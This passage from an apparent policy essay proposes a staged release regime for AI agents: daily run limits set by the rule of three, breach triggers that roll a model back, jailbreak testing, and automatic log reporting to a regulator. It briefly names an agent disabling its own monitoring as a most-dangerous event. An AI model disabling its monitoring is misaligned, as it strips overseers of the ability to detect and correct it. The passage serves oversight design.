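The rule of three connects the entry tests to the limits. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of serious breaches could still be as high as one in 1,000, so employees may make only 1,000 runs a day. If the rate were that high, they would cause about one breach a day, with a 95% chance of the first appearing within three days. If the month passes without one, the upper bound falls to one in 10,000, and the daily limit can rise to 10,000. Each later increase follows the same pattern.

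This holds only if monitors detect every breach, the runs are independent, and use changes little from step to step. The jailbreak test is included because 300,000 runs by honest users provide little evidence of what criminals could do. Payments are limited because a single rare breach could otherwise be extremely expensive.

A trigger should normally send the model back one step. If the breach shows that the earlier step is unsafe too, the model should go back further, as Cruise did when it went from paid rides to testing with safety drivers. The developer should also have to send its logs to the regulator automatically, so that a breach can't go unnoticed for weeks because a report was incomplete.

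A rule that withdraws the model after a single breach would eventually become too strict. At 100 million runs a day, even one breach per billion runs would mean a breach every ten days on average. The regulator would have to set a maximum rate for repairable harms instead, but it could keep the single-breach rule for the most dangerous events, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

If the agent were released to employees first, it would take about five months to reach 100 million runs a day. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in half that time, so developers would need a faster release process for small changes. A model that differs little from its predecessor could start with vetted users if tests of both models found no increase in breaches or dangerous skills. A model with a new skill or more powerful tools should start with employees, even if its predecessor had a good record.
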